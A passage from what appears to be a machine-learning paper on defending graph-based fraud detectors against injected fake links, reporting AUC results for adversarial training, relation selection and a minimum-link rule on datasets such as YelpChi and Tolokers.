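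| Tolokers, R-GCN | 0.649 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Tolokers, trees | 0.524 | 0.680 | 0.734 |

Training helped in every row, often greatly. But only the trees on Amazon scored higher than the same model without links, and by just 0.002. The model without links is the baseline here, as the blind model was for tables, so nearly all of these defences fail. The true worst-case scores could be even lower, because the attacks on these detectors are approximate.

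The linear detector's results suggest that the training method is partly to blame. On YelpChi, training raised the detector's AUC under attack from 0.181 to 0.366, while logistic regression without links scores 0.771. A weak attack can't explain this result, because training and testing both used the exact worst attack. The detector could have matched 0.771 by giving every link a weight of zero, but training never found those weights. Training kept the version with the best average of AUC with and without an attack, and zero weights would have scored 0.771 on that measure, against about 0.57 for the version it kept.

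Links are more useful when they are expensive to fake. On YelpChi with verified identities and a budget of 20, the trained trees scored 0.944, compared with 0.935 without links. The trained R-GCN scored 0.834, almost the same as its counterpart.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim got better results by deciding which links to use before training. Their method proposes up to two detectors that use only some of the relations, attacks both these and the model without links on validation data, and keeps whichever scores best. In the same test with verified identities, the method scored 0.952 with trees and 0.897 with the R-GCN. With cheap identities, it dropped the links and matched the models without them. Across all tests on the five graphs, it chose the model without links 82% of the time.

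The proposed detectors can also ignore a relation for records that have too few links in it. This protects isolated records, because a single injected link would otherwise replace their neighbour average. If the minimum is three links, an attacker who can add only two can't affect an isolated record through that relation. The rule beat both keeping and dropping the relation for only two of the 17 relations tested, same-user links on YelpChi and same-card links on S-FFSD, with AUC gains of up to 0.021 and 0.061 respectively. It never helped when the attacker could add enough links to reach the minimum.
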